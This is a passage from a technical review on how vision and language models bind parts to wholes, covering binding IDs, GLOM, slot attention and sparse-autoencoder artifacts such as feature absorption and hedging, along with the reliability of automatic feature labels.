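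- **Objects of the same class.** The probe was about 13 points worse at telling two objects apart if they belonged to the same class. The gap was only 5 to 6 points for a simple threshold on the similarity of the two vectors, so similar features don't fully explain it.
- **Parts and wholes.** The probe grouped a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with a patch on the rest of the object as often as it grouped two patches of the whole.
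- **Occlusion.** Partly hidden objects seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better, but the difference all but disappeared when Singal compared objects of the same size.

Singal attributes the decay to the network because it appeared with three types of probe. But all three were trained on pairs in which patches of the same object tend to be closer together than patches of different objects. If a probe can read positions from the vectors, it will learn to score distant pairs lower when the other evidence is uncertain. Some of the decay may come from the training pairs, and training the probes on pairs matched for distance would show how much.

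The level at which the curve flattens out is also hard to interpret. The probes were trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probability of 0.43 means that the probe slightly favors "different". Singal interprets this level as a weaker form of binding that depends on class, but it is evidence of binding only if pairs from different objects score lower at the same distance. The distance curves can't show whether they do, because they cover only pairs from the same object.

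### What remains of the claim that networks bind objects

DINOv2's patch vectors contain information about which patches belong to the same object, beyond what can be inferred from the object's class and the similarity of the vectors. This information is most reliable for small objects and nearby patches, so it is weaker than a single label shared by all of an object's patches. In the photograph of the two cars, a probe might well match each wheel to the body directly above it, but two cars side by side are a hard case because they belong to the same class.

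The results are even weaker evidence about parts. "Same object" is a symmetric relation, but "part of" has a direction, since a handle is part of a mug and the mug is not part of the handle. The outline of a mug normally includes its handle, so a probe trained on outlines should group the two whether or not the network represents the handle as a part. To find a part-whole code, an experimenter would need a probe that distinguishes "x is part of y" from "y is part of x".

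### Binding codes in language models

The evidence for labels is much better in language models, because experimenters can alter the vectors at single words and see how the answer changes. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the model adds the same abstract label, a binding ID, to a name and its country. For the pair with number k, the vectors are

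Name: f_E(name) + b_E(k)

Country: f_A(country) + b_A(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second label and the first by averaging over 500 texts. They added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand", which should swap the labels and move Alice to Bangkok. LLaMA 30B's accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' labels instead had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

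The labels seem to be largely independent of content. When Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels from texts with three people and countries and inserted labels from texts about favourite foods, the model was right 80% of the time. With labels from texts about coloured shapes, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A code like this can handle combinations the model has never seen, as expected of a separate code.

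The same paper contains an example of a joint code. Tulu 13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, read answer options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at the end of the options with those from a text in which the letters were swapped. If the model had used binding IDs, this should have changed nothing, because "Negative" and "Positive" were in the same order in both texts. Instead, the model almost always switched to the other letter. The vectors at the end of "Negative" must therefore have contained the letter itself.

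Later work has linked the labels to order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions that encode whether a pair comes first, second or third, and reported that these directions causally affect binding. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that models are commonly found to rely on such order information.

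Order becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters on texts like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question such as "What does Tim love?" They considered three ways to find the answer:

- **Positional:** Tim is in the fourth clause, so retrieve the drink from the fourth clause.
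- **Lexical:** retrieve whatever goes with the word "Tim".
- **Reflexive:** follow a pointer to "tea" that the model has already retrieved.

To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers copied the vector at the last token from a run on a rearranged list, chosen so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer. With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism indicated. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. The positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

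If models track parts in the same way, they could assign a part to a neighbouring object when reading a long description of many objects.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied when binding IDs develop. They trained small models from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", but with arbitrary tokens in place of the words. They swapped the binding IDs and measured how often the answer switched to the other attribute. It always switched when any token could be an entity or an attribute in training. It switched 44% of the time when each token had a fixed role, and 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens. A network without attention also developed binding IDs, so Li and Webb conclude that diverse data matters more than architecture.

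Networks may not represent parts separately from the wholes they belong to. Eyes nearly always appear in faces, so a network has little reason to separate the two, and a joint code may be good enough. This is speculative, because the experiment used much smaller models and unrelated tokens.

Models that process both images and text seem to use an object's location as a label for it. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that some attention heads compute where an object is and others use that location to retrieve its features. This works for a row of separate objects, but a wheel lies within the area of its car, so location alone can't establish which one is part of the other.

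None of these experiments tests a hierarchy, such as a spoke that belongs to a wheel and a wheel that belongs to a car, which requires links at two levels. Feng and Steinhardt found that the labels work almost perfectly for groups of three, such as a name, a country and a hobby, but those groups have links at only one level.

### Networks with a built-in hierarchy

Some researchers have tried to design networks that represent parts and wholes explicitly. Capsule networks, which date from 2017, divide neurons into groups called capsules, each of which outputs a vector for one possible part or whole. They link parts to wholes by checking whether the parts agree:

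1. Each part capsule i multiplies its vector uᵢ by a learned matrix to predict the vector of each possible whole j: ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ.
2. Each whole's vector is a weighted sum of these predictions, Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ, which the network then rescales.
3. The weight cᵢⱼ increases if part i's prediction agrees with the result, and the network repeats the last two steps a few times.

Capsules for an eye and a mouth in their usual arrangement predict the same face, so both are assigned to it. If the mouth is above the eye, the predictions differ. Capsules can therefore respond to the arrangement of parts, which Tomczyk and colleagues' pair terms barely do. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, argue that the assignments become noisy over several layers and that the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical.

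Geoffrey Hinton's GLOM, a 2021 proposal for a network architecture, avoids assigning parts to capsules. Instead, each location in the image has a separate vector for each level of the hierarchy. All the locations in a face should end up with nearly the same vector at the level of the face, so each part has its own copy of the whole's vector. For a picture of two people, the vectors might represent the following:

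| Level | Ann's eye | Ann's mouth | Bob's eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | eye | mouth | eye |
| Object | Ann's face | Ann's face | Bob's face |
| Scene | two people | two people | two people |

GLOM solves the binding problem by giving the two eyes the same vector at the lowest level but different vectors at the level above. The network reaches this state by repeatedly updating each vector using the levels above and below it at the same location, and similar vectors at the same level elsewhere. Information about the face at an eye patch would count as leakage in an ordinary transformer, but GLOM stores it there deliberately, in a known place.

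Singal's results suggest that the same-object signal in DINOv2 varies in strength across an object. If DINOv2 had learned something like GLOM's object level, the signal would be equally strong across the whole object. Modi and Rawat also conclude that transformer layers don't naturally encode part-whole hierarchies.

*Modern GLOM* is a theoretical proposal. Modi and Rawat suggest encoding a part-whole relation in the angle between two vectors, which they call a canonical lock. For example, the vectors for a lip and a face could start at 10° and 40° and later rotate to 100° and 130°. The difference would remain 30°, indicating that they belong together. The paper does not specify how a network should choose the angle. It shows a five-level grouping of one face but defers its quantitative results to a later paper.

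In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) built and tested a hierarchy using slot attention, in which a small set of vectors called slots compete to represent the patches of an image. Their top-down model first divides the image among seven object slots, then divides each object among four part slots. Their bottom-up model starts with 32 part slots and groups them into seven objects. Both learn by reconstructing DINOv2's patch vectors from the slots.

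To test whether the slots are useful, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues passed them to a language model that learned to caption images and answer questions about them. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

| Input to the language model | Captions (CIDEr) | Questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 slots, no hierarchy | 99.3 | 47.5 |
| 35 slots, no hierarchy | 99.2 | 48.1 |
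| Top-down, parts only | 100.2 | 48.6 |
| Top-down, objects and parts | 99.9 | 48.4 |
| Bottom-up, objects and parts | 97.2 | 47.5 |
| DINOv2's patch vectors, no slots | 104.1 | 49.3 |

The top-down model did slightly better than seven ordinary slots. On the questions, however, about two thirds of the improvement from using its objects and parts could come from just having 35 slots. The original patch vectors did best on both tasks. With DINOv3, the top-down model beat seven slots by a larger margin on the questions, 2 to 3 points, but extra slots without a hierarchy again provided much of that gain.

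The slots rarely matched real parts. PACO is a collection of images in which people have outlined objects and their parts. The top-down model located only 2.2% of these parts, counting a part as located if the overlap between the predicted and outlined regions was at least half of their combined area. It located both the part and an object to assign it to in only 0.7% of cases. In those cases it chose the right object 96% of the time, but this step was easy because the model searches for parts inside objects it has already found. The bottom-up results were similar.

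Some of the failures probably come from the coarse grid of 16 by 16 patches, which can't outline small parts accurately. With a looser threshold of a quarter of the combined area, the top-down model located 10.4% of parts.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest that the training objective also contributes to the problem. A model can reconstruct a chair from one slot, from slots for the back, seat and legs, or from slots for many small surfaces, and the objective does not favour the division that people would choose. They recommend adding information from language or from video, where motion can help show which parts belong together.

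## How sparse autoencoders divide wholes from parts

Like slot models, which learn by reconstructing DINOv2's vectors, SAEs are trained on an objective that doesn't favour the parts people would choose. Many dictionaries can reconstruct a network's activations about equally well, and training selects among them partly by how sparsely their latents activate. The resulting dictionary may therefore divide parts from wholes differently from how the network does. A part's latent can depend on context even if the network represents that part the same way everywhere.

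### Why a general latent goes silent

Suppose a network represents "dog" with a unit vector p, and whatever distinguishes poodles from other dogs with a unit vector c at right angles to p. The activation vector is p for most dogs and p + c for a poodle, so c never occurs without p. An SAE with two latents can represent this in two ways:

| Dictionary | Latent | Direction | Activation on another dog | Activation on a poodle |
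|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "dog" | p | 1 | 1 |
| | "poodle" | c | 0 | 1 |
| Merged | "dog" | p | 1 | 0 |
| | "poodle" | (p + c)/√2 | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, since √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c. But on a poodle, the activations add up to 2 in the separate dictionary and only 1.41 in the merged one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the merged dictionary, in which the "dog" latent is inactive on poodles. The encoder can produce this pattern by using p − c as the "dog" latent's encoder vector, which gives an activation of (p − c) · p = 1 on other dogs and (p − c) · (p + c) = 0 on poodles.

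Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. If the "poodle" latent takes over a share δ of the "dog" direction p, its decoder vector becomes c + δp and the "dog" latent's activation on a poodle becomes 1 − δ. Reconstruction is perfect for any δ from 0 to 1, and the activations add up to 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. The proof ignores the length of the decoder vectors. Templeton and colleagues' loss multiplies each activation by that length, so the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to √2.

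To test whether training produces this result, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial vectors built from four directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific direction occurred only together with a more general one, the general latent kept the correct decoder vector but did not activate whenever the specific direction was present. The specific latent's decoder vector became the sum of the two directions.

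Less regular data weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When the specific direction occurred on its own in 5% of cases, the general latent activated at 0.67 on inputs with both directions, compared with 1 on inputs with only the general one. When the general direction varied in strength, the general latent still fired weakly on most inputs with both directions, but it didn't fire when the general direction was at three quarters of its usual strength.

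### A latent for S that misses "short"

The evidence from language models comes from a spelling task. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words and trained a linear probe to detect each letter in the model's activations. They looked for the corresponding latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. In one SAE, a latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

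The "short" latent's decoder vector was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction for S as the main latent's was. But on the word "short", this latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Zeroing the "short" latent affected the model's spelling of the word far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the S component from its decoder vector, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

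The probe detected the S in the same vector on which the S latent did not activate, so the SAE caused the miss. The network's vector contained the information, but the SAE had assigned it to another latent.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates it, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly has the largest effect. It therefore misses cases where the main latents are weakened but still active, as in the toy model. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer.

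### Whether a face latent goes silent on the eyes

The same argument could apply to parts, because attention can add information about the face to the vector at an eye. If the network represents "eye" only at patches where it also represents "face", the earlier result holds with "face" as p and "eye" as c. The "eye" latent incorporates the "face" direction, and the "face" latent does not activate on the eyes.

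This is a prediction, since Chanin and colleagues tested only first letters and the other absorption experiments in this section concern words and categories. In real images the effect would probably be partial, because some eyes appear without faces. In the toy model, a 5% rate of similar exceptions was enough to keep the general latent at two thirds of its usual activation.

An experimenter could test the prediction with the four inputs that cross part and whole, this time measuring the "face" latent at the eye's position. With invented activations, complete absorption would look like this:

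| | Face present | Face absent |
|---|---|---|
| Eye present | 0 | 0 |
| Eye absent | 8 | 0 |

The interaction is 0 − 0 − 8 + 0 = −8. A network that stopped representing the face at eye patches would produce the same numbers, so the experimenter also needs a probe for "face". If the probe detects the face at the eye patch while the latent is inactive, the interaction comes from the dictionary.

Absorption might also explain why the "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2 do not activate on the rabbit. If latents for ears and fur have absorbed the direction of an "Elsewhere" latent, their decoder vectors should have a component along that direction. Researchers could check this without running the network.

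The "eye" latent can lose cases too. Suppose the network uses a separate code, with one direction for "eye" and another for "in a dog's face". If the directions are at right angles, the penalized sum of activations is again 2 with two latents, but √2 with one latent for the combination. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition, and gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" in place of latents for "red" and "triangle".

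A joint code needs a latent for each combination of part and whole, and many SAEs have 65,000 latents or more, enough for thousands of combinations. An SAE could therefore turn a network's separate code into a joint one, so a latent for "eye in a dog's face" is weak evidence that the network itself uses a joint code. If the common combinations have their own latents, the general "eye" latent might fire only on eyes in unusual places, such as on a teapot.

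### Dictionaries with too few latents

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer latents than the network has features. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent picks up some of the other feature's direction.

One of their toy models makes the reason clear. It has a single latent and two directions at right angles. The general direction p occurs alone in 30% of inputs, p + c occurs in 10%, and the rest are empty. If the latent points at an angle θ from p towards c, and the same vector serves as encoder and decoder, the expected squared error is

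0.25 − 0.15 cos 2θ − 0.10 sin 2θ

At θ = 0, where the latent represents only p, the error is 0.10. It is lowest, about 0.07, at θ ≈ 17°, where the latent's component along c is about 30% as large as its component along p. The latent reconstructs p slightly worse there than at θ = 0, but it also reconstructs part of c, which reduces the error by more. Adding a sparsity penalty didn't move the minimum in this model.

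Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. When two features tended to occur together, the latent mixed them only if the sparsity penalty was low. When they tended to occur apart, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second feature, and a higher penalty didn't prevent this. For example, eyes rarely occur near wheels, so an "eye" latent in a small dictionary might subtract evidence for wheels and fire more weakly on an eye painted on a car.

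Absorption and hedging therefore have opposite effects on a "face" latent:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both features have one | Only one feature has one |
| Necessary relation | One feature (almost) always comes with the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on weights | General latent's encoder and specific latent's decoder change | Encoder and decoder change in the same way |
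| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| "Face" latent on an eye in a face | Weaker or silent | Stronger |

The last row is an extrapolation to parts. If it's right, a hedging "face" latent might also respond weakly to a loose eye.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had included parts of features that had no latent of their own, their decoder vectors should lose some of their component along the new latents' directions. They compared this change with the change along random directions, using another copy of the SAE trained for just as long without the extra latents. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

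In one case, a single latent was added to a sparse autoencoder and came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. Among the old latents, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links, lost the largest component along the new latent's direction. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently been representing part of the style-sheet feature too.

### When one direction replaces a family

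*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently from Chanin and colleagues. In Chanin and colleagues' sense, the specific latents survive, but the general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. In *HiPACE*, the specific latents, such as those for apple, banana and pear, disappear into one direction for "fruit".

Zhang and colleagues calculate when this collapse reduces the loss. Each child's vector is v + αrᵢ, where v is a unit vector that the whole family shares, rᵢ is a unit vector specific to the child, and α is the size of the specific part. All these directions are at right angles. If k children are active at once, the SAE can represent them in two ways:

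1. Use one latent per child. Reconstruction is perfect, and the cost is λk, where λ is the price of each active latent.
2. Use one latent for v. This loses all the specific parts, so the cost is α²k + λ.

The second option is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

If α² is 0.25, for example, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five.

With only one active child, using the shared latent raises the loss by α². This limits how well the formula applies to kinds, since a token such as "apple" usually refers to just one fruit. The formula may suit parts better, because after attention a single patch vector could contain information about an eye, a nose and a mouth, all with a shared "face" direction. But it also assumes that the component along this direction grows in proportion to the number of parts present, and it's unclear whether this happens in real networks.

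In an artificial data set, the switch from one option to the other occurred within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 configurations. This mostly checks the algebra, because the test compared the calculated losses of the two options on each sample. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on such data, the results approximately matched the prediction in 12 of 16 configurations.

They then tested public SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, on families of nouns from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder vectors matched the parent than the children. This gap should be larger in families with a lower threshold, which would give a negative correlation. After controlling for family size, the correlation was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. In families they had held out, it was −0.61 and −0.91. Replacing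 the children with random words from other families did not reproduce these correlations.

There are several reasons for caution:

- **The original test failed.** Zhang and colleagues had registered a different test in advance, based on which latent fired most strongly. They expected a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41. They blame family size, and developed the successful measure afterwards, though they fixed it before testing the new families.
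- **The intervention did not separate parent from child.** Adding the parent direction in layer 6 made the model more likely to name the parent category, but adding a child direction had exactly the same median effect.
- **They may have ruled out hedging for the wrong reason.** They argue that hedging can't explain the results because the encoder and decoder vectors of the latents agree closely, with a median cosine of 0.94. But hedging changes both vectors in the same way, so it also predicts close agreement.

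The experiments support a link between the geometry of a word family and the decoder vectors an SAE learns for it. They don't test parts, and an auditor can't use them to predict whether a given latent will miss cases.

### Several latents for one direction

A concept with one latent in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the labels make the division clear.

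The division is harder to notice when it depends on context. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use the term "feature sharding" for latents that have nearly the same decoder vector but fire in different contexts. For example, an SAE might have several latents for colour instead of one, each firing on colours only in certain grammatical settings. Each latent would then depend on context even if the network had a single direction for colour.

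For example, in an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another mainly on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a similarity of only 0.21. In the test data, the first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

Zhang and Wang then added each decoder vector, scaled to the same length, at positions in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. The first vector raised the model's score for a chosen next word by 0.56 on average, and the second by 0.61. Across the prompts, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. The latents therefore have similar effects even though different inputs activate them, at least in this family of prompts.

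The same could happen with a latent for eyes. A dictionary might contain one latent for eyes in portraits and another for eyes in cartoons, with nearly the same decoder vector. Someone who found only the first would wrongly conclude that the network fails to represent eyes in cartoons. Comparing decoder vectors would help find the second. Among the pairs of latents with similar decoder vectors that Zhang and Wang examined, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other did, which is compatible with absorption.

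### Why latents for objects have holes

An SAE for images can also break up a whole because shuffling the patches doesn't change its loss. Suppose a face covers 36 patches and a "face" latent fires on each with an activation of 1. If two latents with the same decoder vector instead fired on alternate patches, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, the reconstruction and the summed activation would be the same as with the single latent, so the loss doesn't favour the latent that covers the whole face.

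The usual sparsity penalty is equivalent to assuming that each patch's code is independent of the others, which Mencattini and colleagues call the independence prior. They show that this assumption is wrong for DINOv2, because a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image do. They also report that latents for objects often have holes, where other latents fire instead. Either absorption by part latents or the chessboard arrangement would produce such holes.

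Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the code for each patch into two:

zᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ

The smooth code sᵢ represents what the patch shares with its neighbours, such as grass or sky. The innovation code rᵢ represents local details, such as edges and small objects. Both have a sparsity penalty, and the loss contains a further term:

(μ/2) [Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

The first and last sums are over pairs of neighbouring patches, with weights wᵢⱼ. The first raises the loss when neighbours have different smooth codes, and the last lowers it when they have different innovation codes. The middle sum stops the last from lowering the loss without limit. Shuffling the patches now changes the loss.

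The encoder computes a patch's smooth code by combining the vectors of neighbouring patches, but not the patch's own. It then subtracts what the smooth code explains and encodes the remainder as the innovation code. Each code has its own part of the dictionary.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial data with known concepts. It recovered the concepts better than an ordinary SAE in 288 of 300 settings, a figure that appears to be an average over four types of SAE. It did better in every setting for two of the types, but in only about 86% of settings for the type with an ordinary ReLU. The data suited the method because they contained both smooth regions and small local spots, although the researchers didn't generate them from exactly the model that Spatial-SAE assumes.

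The DINOv2 results are more informative. One measure takes the latent that best detects each labelled class in ADE20K and divides its F1 score, which combines false detections and misses, by that of a linear probe. With TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active latents, Spatial-SAE raised this ratio from 57.5% to 65.4%. It also raised a score for how consistently the codes follow region outlines from 15.5 to 25.9. A language model that wasn't told which method it was rating also gave Spatial-SAE's latents higher scores for clear activation maps and consistent meaning.

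Spatial-SAE reconstructed its input less accurately than the ordinary SAE. It explained 0.11 less of the variance (on a scale where 1 is perfect) in patterns that change slowly across the image, and 0.37 less in patterns that change from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues call the overall loss modest and argue that concepts aren't found in the fast-changing patterns. This may be true of grass and ceilings, but a small part such as an eye often covers only one or two patches. Spatial-SAE might therefore improve latents for wholes while losing information about their parts.

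The smooth code also creates a new form of context dependence. Because the code doesn't use the patch's own vector, a smooth "face" latent could fire on an eye, where absorption stops an ordinary "face" latent from firing. But it could also fire on a hand that covers part of the face. Its activation at one patch is therefore evidence about the surroundings but gives little information about the patch itself.

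### Dictionaries with a built-in order

Matryoshka SAEs, which Han and colleagues used for their image latents, address absorption more directly, because their first latents must also reconstruct the activation vector alone. With nested dictionaries of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the main part of the loss is

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "dog" latent but not the "poodle" latent. If the "dog" latent is silent on a poodle, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. If the latent fires with an activation of 1, the error is ‖c‖² = 1. Going silent now has a cost.

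Bussmann and colleagues tested this by training a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, the largest of which had 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 active latents per token, its absorption rate in the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. It used one latent per letter instead of the three used by the ordinary SAE. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

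They also compared SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still fired on "Lily".

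But the smallest nested dictionary is a narrow SAE, so it hedges. In the example, its "dog" latent would lean towards c to reduce the error on poodles. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, so that hedging and absorption partly cancelled out. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 recovered the true directions almost perfectly. In Gemma 2 2B, weighting each dictionary about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one improved several benchmark scores. Chanin and colleagues don't expect a single set of weights to work for every feature.

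A Matryoshka SAE doesn't distinguish between parts and kinds. It puts latents first if they help to reconstruct many inputs, regardless of how they relate to later latents. If "face" information is present at many patches, a "face" latent could come early and keep firing on the eyes. If eyes are more common or easier to reconstruct, the "eye" latent could come first. The order doesn't show that an eye belongs to a face. Bussmann and colleagues tested only general and specific features of text.

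The Tree SAE does record a parent for each latent. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange the latents in layers and assign each one to a parent in an earlier layer, or to a root that never restricts it. The child's activation then passes through a gate:

child's final activation = child's activation if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise

Like a Matryoshka SAE, the method must also reconstruct the input from the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on. During training, it moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that are often active or have large reconstruction errors.

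Cao and colleagues argue that firing together is not enough to make two latents parent and child. In one dictionary, a latent for words about time, such as "today", was active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The time latent fired only weakly on these words, and the two meanings are unrelated. They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction d* that represents the child's concept in the network, and calculate

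min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where the other two vectors are the latents' decoder vectors. The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had many more pairs that met both conditions than other SAEs did. Their absorption and splitting were about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and their reconstruction was better. Their main weakness was that many latents never fired. Some assigned pairs still failed the second condition.

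| | Matryoshka SAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The first latents must reconstruct the input alone | The same for layers, and a child needs an active parent |
| Measured benefit | Much less absorption and splitting | Similar absorption and splitting, more valid parent-child pairs |
| Cost | Slightly worse reconstruction, more hedging | Many latents that never fire |
| Relations in the tests | General and specific features of text | General and specific features of text |
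| An eye without a face | "Eye" latent can fire | "Eye" latent is silent if "face" is its parent |

The second condition doesn't reliably separate parts from kinds. If attention has added "face" information to the vectors at eyes, the probe's direction for "eye" may include some of the "face" direction. A "face" latent and an "eye" latent could then pass the test because of this leakage.

The gate would then be a mistake for parts, although it does no harm for kinds such as poodles and dogs. Suppose the network represents an eye equally well with and without a face, and without the gate the "eye" latent would have an activation of 8 in both cases. With "face" as its parent, the latent still has an activation of 8 when the eye is in a face, but 0 when the eye is alone. The interaction is 8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 8, and all of it comes from the gate. Cao and colleagues suggest a softer gate to reduce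 the number of latents that never fire. It would also let the "eye" latent respond, at least weakly, when there is no face.

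## Whether feature labels hold in new contexts

An "eye" latent may depend on a face because of how the network represents eyes, because of absorption, or because of a gate. In each case, an auditor who searches by label learns about the dependence only if the label includes it, which is unlikely given how labels are usually written.

### How a latent gets its label

The usual process has four steps:

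1. **Record activations.** Researchers run a large collection of text through the network and its SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, the online directory Neuronpedia used about 4.7 million tokens of web text, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Input to Output*.
2. **Select examples.** The researchers keep the passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
3. **Describe them.** A language model reads these passages and writes a short phrase that fits them.
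4. **Score the description.** Another language model reads the phrase and some held-out passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score measures how often it is right.

A condition such as "only inside a face" can be lost at each of the last three steps. Suppose a million pictures include 1,000 with an eye in a face and 10 with a loose eye, and a latent fires only on the first kind. The list of its strongest examples would show only eyes in faces, however many loose eyes the collection contained, because the latent doesn't fire on loose eyes. A latent that fires on every eye would have nearly the same list, so the labeller has no reason to write anything more specific than "eye".

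The scoring step probably won't reveal the mistake. If the test uses 50 pictures that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including an eye outside a face. Without such a picture, the labels "eye" and "eye in a face" both get a perfect score.

Counterexamples that closely match a label would help test it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) found in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. They test descriptions on similar sentences that don't activate the latent. For the eye latent, an eye on its own would be an ideal counterexample, but someone has to find or make one.

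High interpretability scores are weak evidence because random baselines can score almost as high as trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs scored 0.90.

Short labels also leave out the conditions under which a latent fires. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand. The labels averaged three words, and 101 latents shared the label "plural nouns". The researchers had recorded in separate notes that some of these latents fired in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", but someone who sees only the label wouldn't know that. The count of 101 is partly due to the data covering 18 layers, since a network may well represent plural nouns in many of them. McCann expects machine-written labels to be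 at least as ambiguous but didn't test any.

A label can include a condition if someone looks for it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent that fires when a word comes up again that "board" followed earlier in the text. The researchers tested two broader labels:

- **"Repetition".** In random repeated text, the latent fired only where "board" was the word to repeat, so this label was too broad.
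- **"The next word is 'board'".** The latent stayed silent on a sentence that broke off at "fingernails on a chalk", where "board" is the obvious next word. It fired once the researchers added an earlier repetition to such prompts, so this label was too broad as well.

The latent sometimes failed to fire even when the text matched the narrower label, often because another word was a better candidate for repetition.

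### The same sentence in two scripts

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels on Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic. A fixed rule converts one script to the other, so an experimenter can change the script without changing the words.

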